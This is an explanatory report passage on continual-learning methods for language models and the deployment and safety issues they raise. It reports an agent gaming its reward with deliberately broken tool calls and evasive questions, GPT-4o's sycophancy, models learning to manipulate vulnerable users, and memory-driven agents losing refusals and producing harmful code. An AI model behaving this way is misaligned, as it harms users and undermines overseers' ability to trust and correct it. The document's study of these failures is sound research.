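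The surprise falls from 4 to 2, and a third presentation of the pair would reduce it to 0.8. Momentum contributes 0.2 to the second change. It is meant to help the memory store what comes just after a surprising event, even if that is not surprising in itself. Decay makes room for new material but makes the memory less accurate. However often the text repeated the pair, this memory would settle at about 1.72 instead of 2.

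The models had 170 to 760 million weights, and Behrouz and colleagues report that Titans can find a planted fact in contexts of more than 2 million tokens. *Titans Revisited* (2025), a smaller reimplementation, confirms that the memory reduces the information lost when a model processes text in chunks. But it also finds that updating only the memory, with the rest of the model frozen, is not enough for meaningful learning during use.

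The changes also don't outlast the text. The later paper *Nested Learning* (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues, 2025) classes such memories as a form of in-context learning, because what they learn disappears when the context does. In terms of the update rule for continual learning, θ is the same at the start of every session. Titans is therefore a way of handling long contexts with a memory of fixed size. An operator could presumably save the memory's weights for each user instead of resetting them, but it would take a different experiment to show that this works over many sessions.

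### Nested Learning and HOPE

*Nested Learning* describes an ordinary language model as having parts that change at two extreme speeds. Attention responds to every new token, while the feed-forward blocks, which hold knowledge from pretraining, never change after release. Behrouz and colleagues add speeds in between. They replace a feed-forward block with a chain of blocks, in which block i updates once every Cᵢ tokens:

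θᵢ ← θᵢ − Σ γ∇L(θᵢ; xₜ), summed over the last Cᵢ tokens

If three blocks update every 10, 100 and 1,000 tokens, a 1,000-token text changes the fast block a hundred times, the middle one ten times and the slow one once. If the fast block overwrites some knowledge, a slower block may still hold it. The slower blocks can also shape the fast block's starting values, so the lost knowledge may return.

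This resembles the division between hippocampus and neocortex that McClelland and colleagues described, but with more than two speeds. It probably delays forgetting more than it prevents it, since the slow block also changes and enough new material would eventually overwrite what it holds. *Introducing Nested Learning* (Behrouz and Mirrokni, 2025), Google's announcement that November, stated a bolder aim, to "mitigate or even completely avoid" catastrophic forgetting.

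HOPE, the model they built on this plan, combines the chain of blocks with a version of Titans that also adjusts how it computes its keys, values and step sizes. Their tests included learning new languages, adding new classes to a classifier and answering questions about new documents. According to Transformer, versions with 760 million to 1.3 billion weights beat standard models on several benchmarks and were better at retaining what they had learned. But these versions are small. Google's Gemini 3 Pro has an estimated trillion weights, nearly 800 times as many as the largest HOPE. The tests also did not show whether HOPE could pick up new skills in real settings, and the roboticist Chris Paxton thought it still seemed far from use on anything beyond toy tasks.

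Whether HOPE's changes last depends on how its operator runs it. In the fully nested version, each faster block resets to its starting values when its context ends, so only changes in the slower blocks can last. Those blocks could in principle keep changing for years.

Bing Liu, the textbook author, told Transformer that the idea behind Nested Learning already existed and that it was no breakthrough for continual learning. He said the researchers were "probably just making the model forget a little bit less". His other objections also apply to other designs. People still hand the model neatly packaged data, and somebody has to work out which parts should update when. If several parts learn at once, it becomes hard to tell which one caused a mistake. When an investor asked Ali Behrouz, the lead researcher on both Google designs, how far his results went towards continual learning, he said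 they might be enough but that he doubted it.

### Training on the text being read

A language model learns in pretraining to predict the next token, and it can go on training in the same way on whatever text a user gives it. Tandon, Dalal and colleagues (2025), in *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context*, built a model that does this. After every batch of b tokens (about 1,000 in their main experiments), it takes the step

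Wᵢ = Wᵢ₋₁ − γ × (1/b) Σ ∇ℓₜ(Wᵢ₋₁)

where ℓₜ is the error in predicting token t. Attention reaches back only 8,000 tokens, so older text can influence the model only through its weights. The updates affect the feed-forward blocks in the last quarter of the layers. Each of these layers also has a second block that stays fixed, to protect what the model learned in pretraining.

This works badly with ordinary weights, because standard training optimizes them to predict well as they stand, but the model needs weights that predict well after a series of updates. Tandon and colleagues therefore had the model update itself on each training text as it would in use. The outer training then adjusted the starting weights W₀ to reduce the error over the whole text. In a small test without any attention, updating ordinary weights hardly helped, but updating weights trained this way made the model perform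 almost as well as one with full attention.

Tandon and colleagues trained a model with 3 billion weights on 164 billion tokens. It predicted texts of up to 128,000 tokens slightly better than a comparable model with full attention, and it processed the longest texts 2.7 times as fast. Some of the advantage in prediction doesn't come from learning from the text, because the model is already ahead in the first 1,000 tokens, before its first update. They suggest that the starting weights can specialise in the text at hand because later updates will prepare the model for what follows.

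The model is poor at recalling details. When the researchers hid a number in 128,000 tokens of irrelevant text, the model with full attention retrieved it 86% of the time and the new model 5%. The new model's attention reaches back only 8,000 tokens, about 6% of the text, so it seems to have found the number only when it fell within that range. Compression keeps information that helps predict the rest of the text, and an isolated number doesn't help with that. An agent that learned a client's habits this way would still have to look up details such as the account number.

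Training is also slow. At a text length of 8,000 tokens, which usually accounts for most of the computation in pretraining, training took 3.4 times as long as for a standard model.

Tandon and colleagues present their method as continual learning, and within one document it is, since earlier reading improves later predictions. But the weights return to W₀ after each document, so nothing learned from one carries over to the next. They remark that people don't constantly reset their minds, and cite an experiment with a robot's video stream in which skipping the reset produced a much larger improvement. On a stream of unrelated jobs, skipping it would bring back the problem of forgetting.

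### SEAL: a model that writes its own training material

SEAL, introduced in *Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025), makes weight changes that are meant to last. Lampinen and colleagues had shown that models learn facts much better when their training data include rephrasings and inferences. SEAL uses reinforcement learning to make a model better at writing such material.

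The model reads a passage and writes a list of its implications, called a self-edit. The software trains a LoRA adapter on the list to teach the model the passage, then tests the adapted model with questions about the passage without showing it the text. To teach the model how to prepare passages for learning, the software repeats this with several self-edits for each passage and trains the model to write more like the one that led to the best answers.

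The table gives the percentage of questions that a model with 7 billion weights answered correctly. In the first column the model learned one passage at a time, and in the second it learned 200 together.

| Training material | One passage | 200 passages |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7 | 32.7 |
| The passage alone | 33.5 | 32.2 |
| Passage and the model's own implications, before reinforcement learning | 39.7 | 41.0 |
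| Passage and implications by GPT-4.1 | 46.3 | 39.4 |
| SEAL | 47.0 | 43.8 |

Training on the passage alone taught the model almost nothing. After two rounds of reinforcement learning on 50 passages, the model wrote slightly better training material for itself than the much larger GPT-4.1 wrote for it.

Zweiger and colleagues also tried SEAL on puzzles from Chollet's ARC. Here the self-edit specified how to vary the examples, for instance by rotating them, and which training settings to use. Self-edits led to a correct answer 72.5% of the time, compared with 20% before reinforcement learning. But the test used only eight puzzles, which the researchers had chosen because a small model could solve them with the right settings.

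When SEAL learned one passage after another and kept every change, its answers about the earlier passages gradually got worse, though its performance did not collapse. It had no protection against forgetting. It was also slow, since testing a single self-edit took 30 to 45 seconds. *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026) notes that a self-edit could in principle be any program, including one that changes the harness, but that SEAL's model can choose only the training data and a few settings for a fixed update procedure.

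### Changing only a few memory slots

Lin and colleagues, most of them at Meta, tried to avoid forgetting by changing very few weights at a time. In their 1.3-billion-weight model, a memory layer replaces one of the feed-forward blocks. The layer has a million slots, each with a key and a value. For each token, the model finds the 32 slots with the best-matching keys for each of four heads and combines their values. These keys and values are trained weights, so they last, unlike those in a context window.

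Training every slot that a new fact activates still causes catastrophic forgetting, because some of those slots serve general purposes such as grammar. Lin and colleagues therefore pick slots with a formula from document search, which scores a word highly if it is common in one document and rare elsewhere. The score of slot i is

(uses of slot i in this batch ÷ all slot uses in this batch) × log((N + 1)/(nᵢ + 1))

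N is the number of batches in a sample of ordinary pretraining text, here 1,000, and nᵢ is the number of those batches that use slot i. If all 1,000 batches use a slot, the logarithm is log(1,001/1,001) = 0, so the slot never changes, however active it is. If only nine batches use it, the logarithm is log(1,001/10), or about 4.6. Training then updates only the 500 slots with the highest scores.

The researchers taught the model 1,000 facts, one after another, then tested it on NaturalQuestions, a separate set of general-knowledge questions. Its score, which measures how far its answers overlap with the correct ones, fell by 89% after full finetuning and by 71% with LoRA, but by only 11% with sparse memory finetuning, which learned the new facts at least as well. Each method used the optimiser that suited it best. When all three used the same optimiser, the sparse method forgot more than before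 but still less than the others.

*Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026) adds memory layers to models that are already trained, so developers don't have to pretrain a new model to get them. The models again learned quickly and forgot little. With full fine-tuning, they learned less and became much worse at mathematical reasoning.

Elastic weight consolidation also protects the weights that old knowledge relies on, but it must estimate their importance from the old task's error. A memory layer makes this easier, because the software can count which slots the model uses. A fact such as the year a bridge opened fits into a few slots that nothing else uses, but a skill may not. An editor's sense of what an audience likes, for example, affects nearly every decision she makes, and McClelland and colleagues explained why knowledge stored in separate places generalises poorly. The experiments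 taught facts and documents, so they don't settle whether a few slots could hold such a skill.

### Why models forget less when they train on their own answers

Another way to limit forgetting is to choose training data that changes the model's behaviour as little as possible. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld and colleagues had found that reinforcement learning forgets less than imitating answers from another source, and that the shift in the model's output probabilities predicts the loss. A standard measure of such a shift is the KL divergence:

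KL(new‖old) = Σ new × ln(new/old)

The sum runs over all possible answers. Suppose a model answers a question wrongly with probability 0.6 and gives the correct answers X and Y with probabilities 0.3 and 0.1. The smallest change that makes it always right keeps X three times as likely as Y, at 0.75 and 0.25, and has a divergence of ln 2.5, or about 0.92. If the training data contain only Y, the model has to learn to always answer Y, and the divergence is ln 10, or about 2.3, although both models score 100% on the question.

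Reinforcement learning tends to produce the smaller change because it builds on answers the model already gives. It also lowers the probability of failed answers, which another group had proposed as the reason it causes less forgetting. To separate the two explanations, Shenfeld and colleagues tested methods with and without penalties for failed answers. Models trained on their own current answers, which is called on-policy training, forgot less either way.

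Reinforcement learning is not essential for limiting forgetting. In a toy task where any even digit counted as a correct label for an even number, the researchers calculated which labels would require the least change. A network trained to imitate those labels forgot even less than one trained by reinforcement learning. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) likewise attributes the benefit mainly to on-policy data, since a simple reinforcement learning algorithm resisted forgetting as well as a more elaborate one.

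One of its findings is harder to fit into this account. A model that trained on answers it had generated before training began still forgot severely. If those answers were the correct ones among its own, they should have contained X and Y in a three-to-one ratio and required only the smallest change. Perhaps repeated training on a fixed sample makes a model imitate those answers too closely. Forgetting fell when the model generated new answers at the start of each pass through the data. This is useful in practice because generating new answers at every step takes a lot of computation.

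### Self-distillation

Reinforcement learning needs a score for each answer, which most jobs don't provide. Often there is only an example of good work. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, found a way to learn from examples on-policy. One model plays two roles. As the teacher, it sees a question x together with an expert's answer c, while as the student it sees only the question. The student writes an answer, and training moves its probabilities for each token of that answer towards the teacher's. The quantity to minimise is

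KL(student given x ‖ teacher given x and c)

The method thus uses in-context learning to produce a target for the weights. On tasks that involved calling software tools, a model with 7 billion weights chose the right call 42% of the time by itself and every time when it acted as the teacher, with the expert's answer in view. The researchers read 50 of the teacher's explanations and found them all sound, which suggests that it did more than copy the answer. The teacher also diverged less from the original model (0.68) than a model fine-tuned on the expert's answers did (1.26).

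*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, explains the difference between imitation and reinforcement learning by the direction of the divergence each minimises. Imitation samples answers from the training data, while reinforcement learning samples them from the model. Shenfeld and colleagues derived their method from the reinforcement learning version, but got the best results when they reversed the formula for each token and still had the student generate the text. Training the student on the teacher's answers worked less well than training it on its own answers. The source of the text therefore seems to matter more than the formula used to compare the probabilities.

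The test of learning new facts used Wikipedia articles about natural disasters in 2025, which the model could not have known about. Some questions asked about the facts directly, while others relied on them indirectly, such as which countries required international aid that year.

| Method | Direct questions, every detail right (%) | Indirect questions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 0 | 0 |
| Further pretraining on the articles | 9 | 7 |
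| Fine-tuning on questions and answers | 80 | 80 |
| Self-distillation | 89 | 98 |
| No training, right article in the context | 91 | 100 |

The facts were thus almost as useful in the weights as in the context window. The last row is a demanding comparison, because the software always supplied the right article, while real retrieval sometimes fails.

The researchers also taught one model three skills in turn: answering chemistry questions, using software tools and clinical reasoning. With ordinary fine-tuning, the model quickly got worse at each skill once training on the next began. With self-distillation, it improved at each new skill and kept the earlier ones, along with its general abilities.

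Larger models benefit more from self-distillation, presumably because they are better at learning from an example in context. On the chemistry questions, self-distillation did worse than ordinary fine-tuning at 3 billion weights, but 4 points better at 7 billion and 7 points better at 14 billion. If this trend continues, the method should work better still on the leading models, which are far larger.

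Self-distillation takes about 2.5 times as much computation as fine-tuning and four times as long. The student model also learns unwanted patterns, such as beginning with "Based on the text" when there is no text, which the researchers suppressed by ignoring the first few tokens in training. The model still loses some earlier abilities, and the method struggled to teach step-by-step reasoning to a model that didn't already use it. It did better with a model that already reasoned at length. When the training data for medical questions gave only final answers, ordinary fine-tuning lowered that model's accuracy from 31.2% to 23.5%, while self-distillation raised it to 43.7%. However, *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models* (2026) reports failures of related methods in reasoning models and links them to "forking suppression", which roughly means that training discourages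 the model from branching into other lines of thought. That work studied self-improvement on problems with checkable answers, so its findings may not apply to adding knowledge.

### What people still have to supply

By mid-2026 researchers had several methods that update weights with little forgetting, but none worked well in every setting. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) compared eight methods on sequences of tasks in which either the subject or the facts changed. Methods that revise the prompt adapted quickly but overwrote earlier abilities, while distillation accumulated knowledge steadily but was slow to incorporate updates. Compressing the context saved computation but didn't help the model learn new tasks. Reinforcement learning during use handled changing facts best but performed worse when the rewards were unreliable.

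Forgetting may be nearly solved for some tasks. *Achieving Upper Bound Accuracy of Joint Training in Continual Learning* (2025) surveys work on classifiers that learn new categories a few at a time. The best approach matches the accuracy of a classifier trained on all the categories at once, which is the most one can expect. It does this by leaving the pretrained model's internal representations unchanged. Such a classifier could, for example, store the average representation of each category and assign a new image to the category with the nearest average. Learning a new category then means storing one more average, without changing the others. In a conference talk, *Is Continual Learning Easy with a Foundation Model?*, Liu asked whether results like these mean that continual learning is easy once the underlying model is strong.

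These methods would help Patel's biologist, who has to tell macrophages from similar-looking dots, if the pretrained model already represents the difference. But someone would still have to notice that the distinction matters and label some dots. Liu's requirements for humanlike learning included collecting one's own training data and working out what problem to solve, and none of the methods in this section does either. Zweiger and colleagues gave SEAL its passages, Lin and colleagues supplied facts already written as statements, and self-distillation starts from an expert's answer. Tandon and colleagues' model trains on everything it reads, including its own output, without choosing what to learn from. An agent that handles 100,000 tokens a day would have to decide which few hundred contain a lesson. Agents that keep notes have the same problem, and storing the lesson in the weights instead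 does not solve it.

These methods also rely on people to define success. SEAL learns to write self-edits only because each passage comes with questions and correct answers. Zweiger and colleagues suggest that the model could write the questions itself while it still has the passage in view. That might work for facts, but an editor can't learn from a passage whether her cut was good. Training a model to predict text doesn't solve this, since it can become very good at predicting a bad editor's cuts. In most jobs, the evidence comes from the reactions of colleagues and customers, which are sparse and inconsistent, and unreliable rewards harmed reinforcement learning in the comparison of eight methods. Shenfeld and colleagues leave learning from user conversations and imperfect examples to future work.

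The experiments are also short compared with a job. An agent that updated its weights after every workday would make about 250 updates a year. Lin and colleagues made more than that, adding 1,000 facts in one test and 1,824 pieces of documents in another, but each update added a small item of much the same kind. The self-distillation experiments taught only three skills, though these differed more from one another. Dohare and colleagues' networks lost their ability to learn over hundreds or thousands of tasks, so success with three skills is weak evidence that a language model would still learn as well at the end of a year as at the start.

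## What it takes to deploy a model that keeps changing

By September 2025 the company Cursor, which makes a code editor, was using its users' work to update a language model's weights several times a day. The model, called Tab, predicts what a programmer will do next. The programmer presses the Tab key to accept a suggestion.

### Cursor's update cycle

A system that learns from live use needs a supply of experience, and Cursor Tab has an unusually good one. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain report in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* that the model runs whenever someone types a character or moves the cursor, more than 400 million times a day, and that the company can see which suggestions people accept.

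The company then has to decide what counts as a success. Suppose it wants Tab to show a suggestion only if the programmer is at least 25% likely to accept it. It can give a reward of 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

which is positive only when p is above 25%. The real reward is more complicated and also takes account of the suggestion's size.

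Cursor updates its model's weights by reinforcement learning. Its method needs data from the current version, so after each update the company releases the new version and collects reactions to it before training again. One round took 1.5 to 2 hours.

The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, but its acceptance rate was 28% higher, so the number of accepted suggestions was almost unchanged (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01). The model seems to have learned mainly when not to make a suggestion.

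Cursor later applied the approach to Composer, an agent that carries out whole programming tasks. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a cycle of about five hours that uses billions of tokens from users' sessions. Before each release, Cursor tests the new version for lost abilities. In a live trial, the agent's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, and dissatisfied replies from users fell by 3.13%.

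Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026), in *Position*, argue that a deployed system should never stop learning if it still receives a reward signal and its environment is too complex for it to master. They cite Tab and the ride-hailing company Lyft, which in 2021 began matching drivers to passengers with a system that learned from each outcome. The system increased Lyft's revenue by more than $30 million a year. Both cases show that narrow learning from live use already works commercially. But Cursor compared Tab with an older model, not with a frozen copy of the new model at its best, so its figures don't show how much Tab gains by continuing to learn. They also don't show that Tab can learn a new kind of work or one programmer's habits.

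A company also needs to be able to notice when a new version is bad and withdraw it. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update that made GPT-4o flatter ChatGPT's users, fuel their anger and encourage impulsive decisions. OpenAI had added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which probably favoured agreeable answers. The standard tests generally looked good, and so did a trial with a small number of users. Some expert testers felt that the model was slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and released the update.

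The release began on a Thursday, and by Sunday the problem was clear. The full rollback started on Monday and took about 24 hours. A company that released a version every five hours would have put out more than a dozen between Thursday and Sunday, and would then have had to work out which one to restore.

### One model for everyone or one for each customer

Cursor uses a single model that learns from everybody. This is the cheapest kind of learning model to serve, because a processor can load the weights once and apply them to many users' requests together. Lessons can spread to all users within hours, but only if the users have those lessons in common. If half of Cursor's customers write dates with the day first and the other half put the month first, their feedback pulls the same weights in opposite directions.

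Sharing is also the worst arrangement for privacy, because one customer's work can influence what the model writes for another. Marek and colleagues found that models can reproduce text much like their training data, so a developer cannot assume that private text used in training will stay private. *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026), from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, points out that nobody knows how to reliably remove a learned pattern from weights, which makes private text difficult to remove later.

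Separate weights for each customer avoid most of this, though material from one employee might still reach another in the same firm. If a customer leaves, the company can delete that customer's weights. A full copy of a model with 7 billion weights takes 14 GB at two bytes per weight, so a thousand customers would need 14 TB. A rank-16 adapter on four 4,096-by-4,096 matrices in each of 32 layers takes only 34 MB, or 34 GB for all thousand. Adapters also keep much of the efficiency of processing customers' requests together. Since W′x = Wx + BAx, the processor can compute the large term Wx for all customers at once and then add each customer's small BAx.

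Training separate weights for each customer is difficult because a single customer produces little data. Cursor says that feedback from live use is noisy and that training needs large batches to make progress. A firm with a thousand agents, each handling 100,000 tokens a day, would take ten days to produce one billion tokens, whereas Composer's training uses billions in each five-hour cycle. Separate weights therefore need a training method that extracts more from each example, such as self-distillation. Cursor is exploring versions of Composer for particular organisations. Engram, a start-up described in Sequoia Capital's *Memory and Continual Learning*, wants to train a team's knowledge into the weights so that the model has a long-standing employee's knowledge of the company.

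Most developers instead collect data and retrain in batches. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in roughly its first year. A model retrained this way costs no more to serve than any other shared model, and the developer has time to remove private material before training and to test the new version thoroughly. But a correction may not take effect for months. Developers can also combine live updates with batch retraining. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* reports that the company scaled up its training and built more complex practice environments, so frequent live updates had not replaced larger, occasional training runs.

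### Learning what users reward

A model that learns from feedback may find ways to earn the reward without doing the task. Cursor at first discarded examples in which Composer called a tool incorrectly, so Composer learned to make broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail, which avoided the penalty for failing. Later it began to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it could not lose reward for code it had not written. Cursor changed the reward in both cases.

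Jackson, Trapani and colleagues argue that such tricks are harder to get away with in live use than in simulation, because people trying to finish a job will object. This is plausible for programming, where users can run the code to see whether it works, but less so for advice. Someone who wants encouragement to leave her job may give a thumbs-up to the answer that harms her, and GPT-4o's trial users liked the sycophantic version.

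The harm may also fall on only a few users. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams and Carroll (2024) trained models on feedback from simulated users, some of whom were easy to manipulate. Even when only 2% were vulnerable, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while treating the others properly. A company that checked average ratings would probably miss this, because 98% of users would notice nothing and the manipulated ones would give higher ratings.

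Some users will mislead a model on purpose. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) showed with small models that one ordinary user could use ratings to plant false information in a shared model.

Nathan Lambert worries about the company that owns the system. In Interconnects' *What comes next with reinforcement learning*, he compares continual learning to TikTok's feed, which can work out a viewer's interests within minutes. Because a language model is much more capable and takes part in more private conversations, he considers a fast, personal feedback loop to a company "a technology I don't even want to try". He would welcome continual learning if companies' incentives were aligned with those of their users.

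Lambert prefers memory features, or eventually models that learn on the user's own device. He expects leading developers to resist making a model for each person because serving many users with a few models gives them economies of scale. A local model would keep the user's data from the company, but it could still learn to flatter the user if it trained on their approval. OpenAI found that memory also made sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad effect.

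### Safety tests and later learning

At Davos in January 2026, the computer scientist Yejin Choi argued for continual learning because people learn from the day they are born. She remarked that students of machine learning are taught to keep training and testing apart, and that mixing them is "almost a sin". According to the transcript in Digital Watch's *Next Phase of Intelligence* (2026), Yoshua Bengio, another AI researcher on the panel, warned that after enough such learning "all the safety tests that we did previously may not be valid anymore", though the publication Transformer attributed the warning to Choi.

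Choi answered that an AI that understood human norms and values from the start would build all its later learning on them. Bengio asked what would stop it from exploiting its reward. She replied that it should balance many values, as people do, rather than pursue a single reward.

Her answer requires the values to survive later training, and in current models they often don't. Developers usually add safety training near the end, so it has the final influence on how the model behaves. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* calls this a "last-mover advantage", which safety training loses if the model keeps learning after release. Even harmless new data can weaken the safety training. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) describes earlier experiments in which training on ordinary instructions sharply reduced two models' refusals of harmful requests within five steps.

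In *SafeAnchor*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) tested the effects of several updates by training a Llama 2 chat model with 7 billion weights on medicine, then law, then programming, with 5,000 examples of each. They measured safety with a score that combines refusals of harmful requests, truthfulness and lack of bias.

| Method | Safety score | Score on the three subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 91.4 | 38.2 |
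| Ordinary LoRA adapters | 43.6 | 62.7 |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 52.1 | 59.4 |
| 10% safety examples mixed in | 64.8 | 60.9 |
| SafeAnchor | 85.2 | 61.4 |

SafeAnchor, their own method, estimates which directions of change in the adapter's weights affect safety and removes most of each update's component along those directions. The two-weight model of forgetting shows why this can work. Task A depends only on the sum of the weights, so the direction to protect is (1, 1). Task B's gradient is (w₁, 0), and removing its component along (1, 1) leaves (w₁/2, −w₁/2). Each step then lowers w₁ and raises w₂ by the same amount, and the model reaches (0, 2), the solution that elastic weight consolidation did not reach.

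After each subject, the software also tests the model on 200 harmful requests. If refusals have fallen more than 5% below the original rate, it briefly trains the model on safety examples. Only 3 of 15 updates needed this extra training.

SafeAnchor kept 93.2% of the original safety score after three updates. If the loss continued at the same rate, about half the score would be gone after 30 updates. The retest should catch such a decline in refusals, because it always compares the model with the original, but it doesn't measure truthfulness or bias. The experiment used small models from 2023, and the leading models of late 2026 may be more robust or less so.

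Other remedies change the training data or the model's character. Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, found that the examples with the largest gradients do the most damage, so they exclude these from training. *Angles of attack for continual learning safety* proposes research on training an assistant's character so that later fine-tuning cannot easily override it. The damage may also be repairable. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) attributes the loss of refusals to a disrupted mechanism near the model's output, and argues that this explains why safety is easy to lose but recoverable.

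The researchers chose harmless training data in these experiments, and live feedback could be worse. The Oxford initiative describes a hypothetical coding assistant whose users object when it refuses a request. Most of them have a legitimate reason for asking, so an assistant that learns from their satisfaction gradually refuses less. But a criminal is just as pleased as a security tester when the assistant complies. Users' approval contains no information about harm to other people, so collecting more of it would not correct the error.

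### Could models be safer without continual learning?

In February 2026 Dario Amodei suggested to the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat that withholding continual learning might help make AI safe. He said that millions of copies of a model may meet very different situations, but with fixed weights they are all the same agent, which has made alignment easier. He doubted that continual learning was necessary and said it would introduce new alignment problems. Countries might agree by treaty to avoid it, and although he remained sceptical of such treaties, he thought this kind at least did not seem "dead on arrival". This is consistent with the optimistic forecast he gave Patel that month, since developers could solve continual learning and still decide not to use it.

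However, a model's behaviour can change even when its weights are fixed. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) had a coding agent with fixed weights work through three rounds of ordinary software tasks and write down strategies that had helped. The agent refused 99.4% of requests for harmful code without these notes, but only 54.4% with them. The share of requests for which it produced harmful code rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. With the notes, it still failed at more than half of the requests it did not refuse.

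The researchers also gave several leading models records of past cases that included customers' reactions. In more than 60% of test cases, models including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro did what had earned good ratings before, even though it harmed the user or the business. For example, a service agent might offer refunds that nobody had asked for. The researchers wrote these records themselves, so the result shows that memory can mislead a model, but not how often this happens in practice.

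Notes still have advantages for safety. An operator can read and delete them, and can also return the agent to exactly the state that testers examined, which Amodei's argument requires. Reading them may not be enough, though, because advice that is harmless in itself, such as to keep trying until the code runs, could make an agent less likely to refuse. A bad lesson can also spread among agents that share a store of notes, without any change to the weights.

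*Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories* counts learning through context, stored notes or weight changes as continual learning, and proposes testing how a system's behaviour develops over time. A treaty that used this definition would cover the memory features that Anthropic sells. A narrower ban on changing weights during use might not cover Composer, because Cursor keeps each version fixed until it has trained and tested the next one.

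It would make more sense to limit how far a system can change without a new test, whether the change is in its weights or its notes. Rules based on a model's abilities when it first goes on sale could miss such changes, as Lawfare notes. The Oxford initiative suggests retesting a system automatically once it has changed by more than a set amount from the tested version, and keeping logs of what it has learned. It says none of these measures is fully developed. A system that learns from everything it encounters may also learn from frequent tests, and get better at passing them without becoming safer.

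## 2026: tests of whether agents improve with experience

Most benchmarks for AI agents start a fresh session for every problem and average the scores. The average measures how capable an agent was at release, but not whether it would improve with practice, because the agent carries nothing from one problem to the next. *Beyond Static Intelligence* (Asawa, 2026) points out that a model can therefore score well without learning from experience.

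To measure whether an agent improves with experience, researchers have to run it on the same problems twice, once with its earlier experience and once without. Giving it all the problems in one long session is not enough, because some problems may be harder than others. If its score rises from 60% on the first ten problems to 70% on the last ten, the last ten may simply have been easier. The agent may also have improved despite a flat score if the problems got harder.

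### How Continual Learning Bench measures gain

*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, June 2026) made this comparison with six tasks: repairing software, monitoring radio signals, estimating patients' survival, querying a database, playing poker and forecasting sales. Each task is a series of 12 to 120 related problems with a hidden structure, such as an opponent's fixed habits or the layout of a database. The structure is specific to the task, so a model can't have learned it in training, but the agent can work it out from the results of earlier problems. Two or three experts reviewed each task to check that it was realistic and that a worker with a memory would improve at it.

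Every system goes through the problems with its history and again with a reset before each one. If r₁ is its average score with history, r₀ its average without, and r_max the highest possible average, then

normalised gain = (r₁ − r₀) / (r_max − r₀)

A system that scores 0.40 out of 1 without history and 0.55 with it has gained 0.15 of a possible 0.60, or 25%. A system that scores 0.80 both times is better at the task but has gained nothing. Because the gain is divided by the room left for improvement, a rise from 0.80 to 0.85 also counts as 25%, although it is only a third as large in points.

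Gain alone can mislead. In the survival task, a negative score means the agent's estimates were worse than using the study's average for every group of patients. Claude Sonnet 4.6 with a notepad scored −0.78 in total, but its gain was positive because it scored −1.58 without its notes. For this reason, Asawa and colleagues also report a reward score, which compares each system with a fixed reference, GPT-5.4 without history.

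### The database task

In the database task, an agent answers 40 questions about a collection of Amazon product reviews that it has never seen. It can run up to 15 exploratory queries before each answer. A correct answer after q queries scores 1 − q/15, and a wrong answer scores 0.

The designers made the data awkward in realistic ways. They abbreviated column names, such as "vrf" for a verified purchase. Electronics prices are in cents, while office product and musical instrument prices are in dollars. Another column contains old average ratings for only 30% of the office products.

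Question 8 asks for the number of verified purchases in electronics. An agent that remembers where the electronics reviews are and what "vrf" means can answer after one query and score 0.93. Without its history, it would need two or three queries to find this out again and score 0.87 or 0.80.

After question 20 the designers migrate the database, as a company might when updating its systems. They add a column of updated electronics prices but keep the old one. They split the review dates for musical instruments into years and months and delete 30% of the original dates. They also rename one table as "legacy" and remove some of its rows. A query on the old price column still runs without an error, so an agent that relies on its memory can quickly get a wrong answer and earn nothing.

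The best system on this task was Claude Code running Sonnet 4.6, which scored 22.1 points out of 40 with history and 8.2 without, a gain of 44%. Sonnet 4.6 with its full history in context gained 25%, mainly by avoiding the zeros it often got without history, but its score did not rise steadily over the 40 questions. Asawa and colleagues also found that agents often kept relying on incorrect early assumptions about the database, even after feedback that their answers were wrong.

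### Plain context and memory systems

The simplest method, keeping the whole history in the context window, had the highest gain across the six tasks. The table gives the gains in the paper and the slightly different ones on the public leaderboard in late November 2026, from the *Continual Learning Bench* page of Snorkel AI, a company that helped build the benchmark. Mem0 extracts facts at each step and retrieves the ten most relevant. The notepad is a set of notes that the model revises.

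| System | Model | Gain in paper (%) | Gain on leaderboard (%) | Cost of one run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full history in context | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.4 | 24.1 | $30 |
| Claude Code | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23.9 | 24.1 | $39 |
| Mem0 | GPT-5.4 | 20.2 | 22.4 | $18 |
| Full history in context | GPT-5.4 | 20.1 | 18.9 | $18 |
| Full history in context | Claude Opus 4.7 | 19.5 | 19.5 | $50 |
| Notepad | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18.2 | 18.2 | $32 |
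| Codex | GPT-5.4 | 14.6 | 12.0 | $27 |
| ACE | GPT-5.4 | 8.6 | 7.7 | $63 |
| Notepad | GPT-5.4 | 7.8 | 15.6 | $14 |

The results suggest that no memory system clearly beat plain context overall, and that ACE did much worse at the highest cost. Asawa and colleagues go further and conclude that plain context outperforms systems built to manage memory. That is too strong for Mem0. By gain, Mem0 equals plain context on GPT-5.4 in the paper and beats it on the leaderboard, though its reward score is lower in both. The margins of error are also wide, up to 9 points for the systems near the top.

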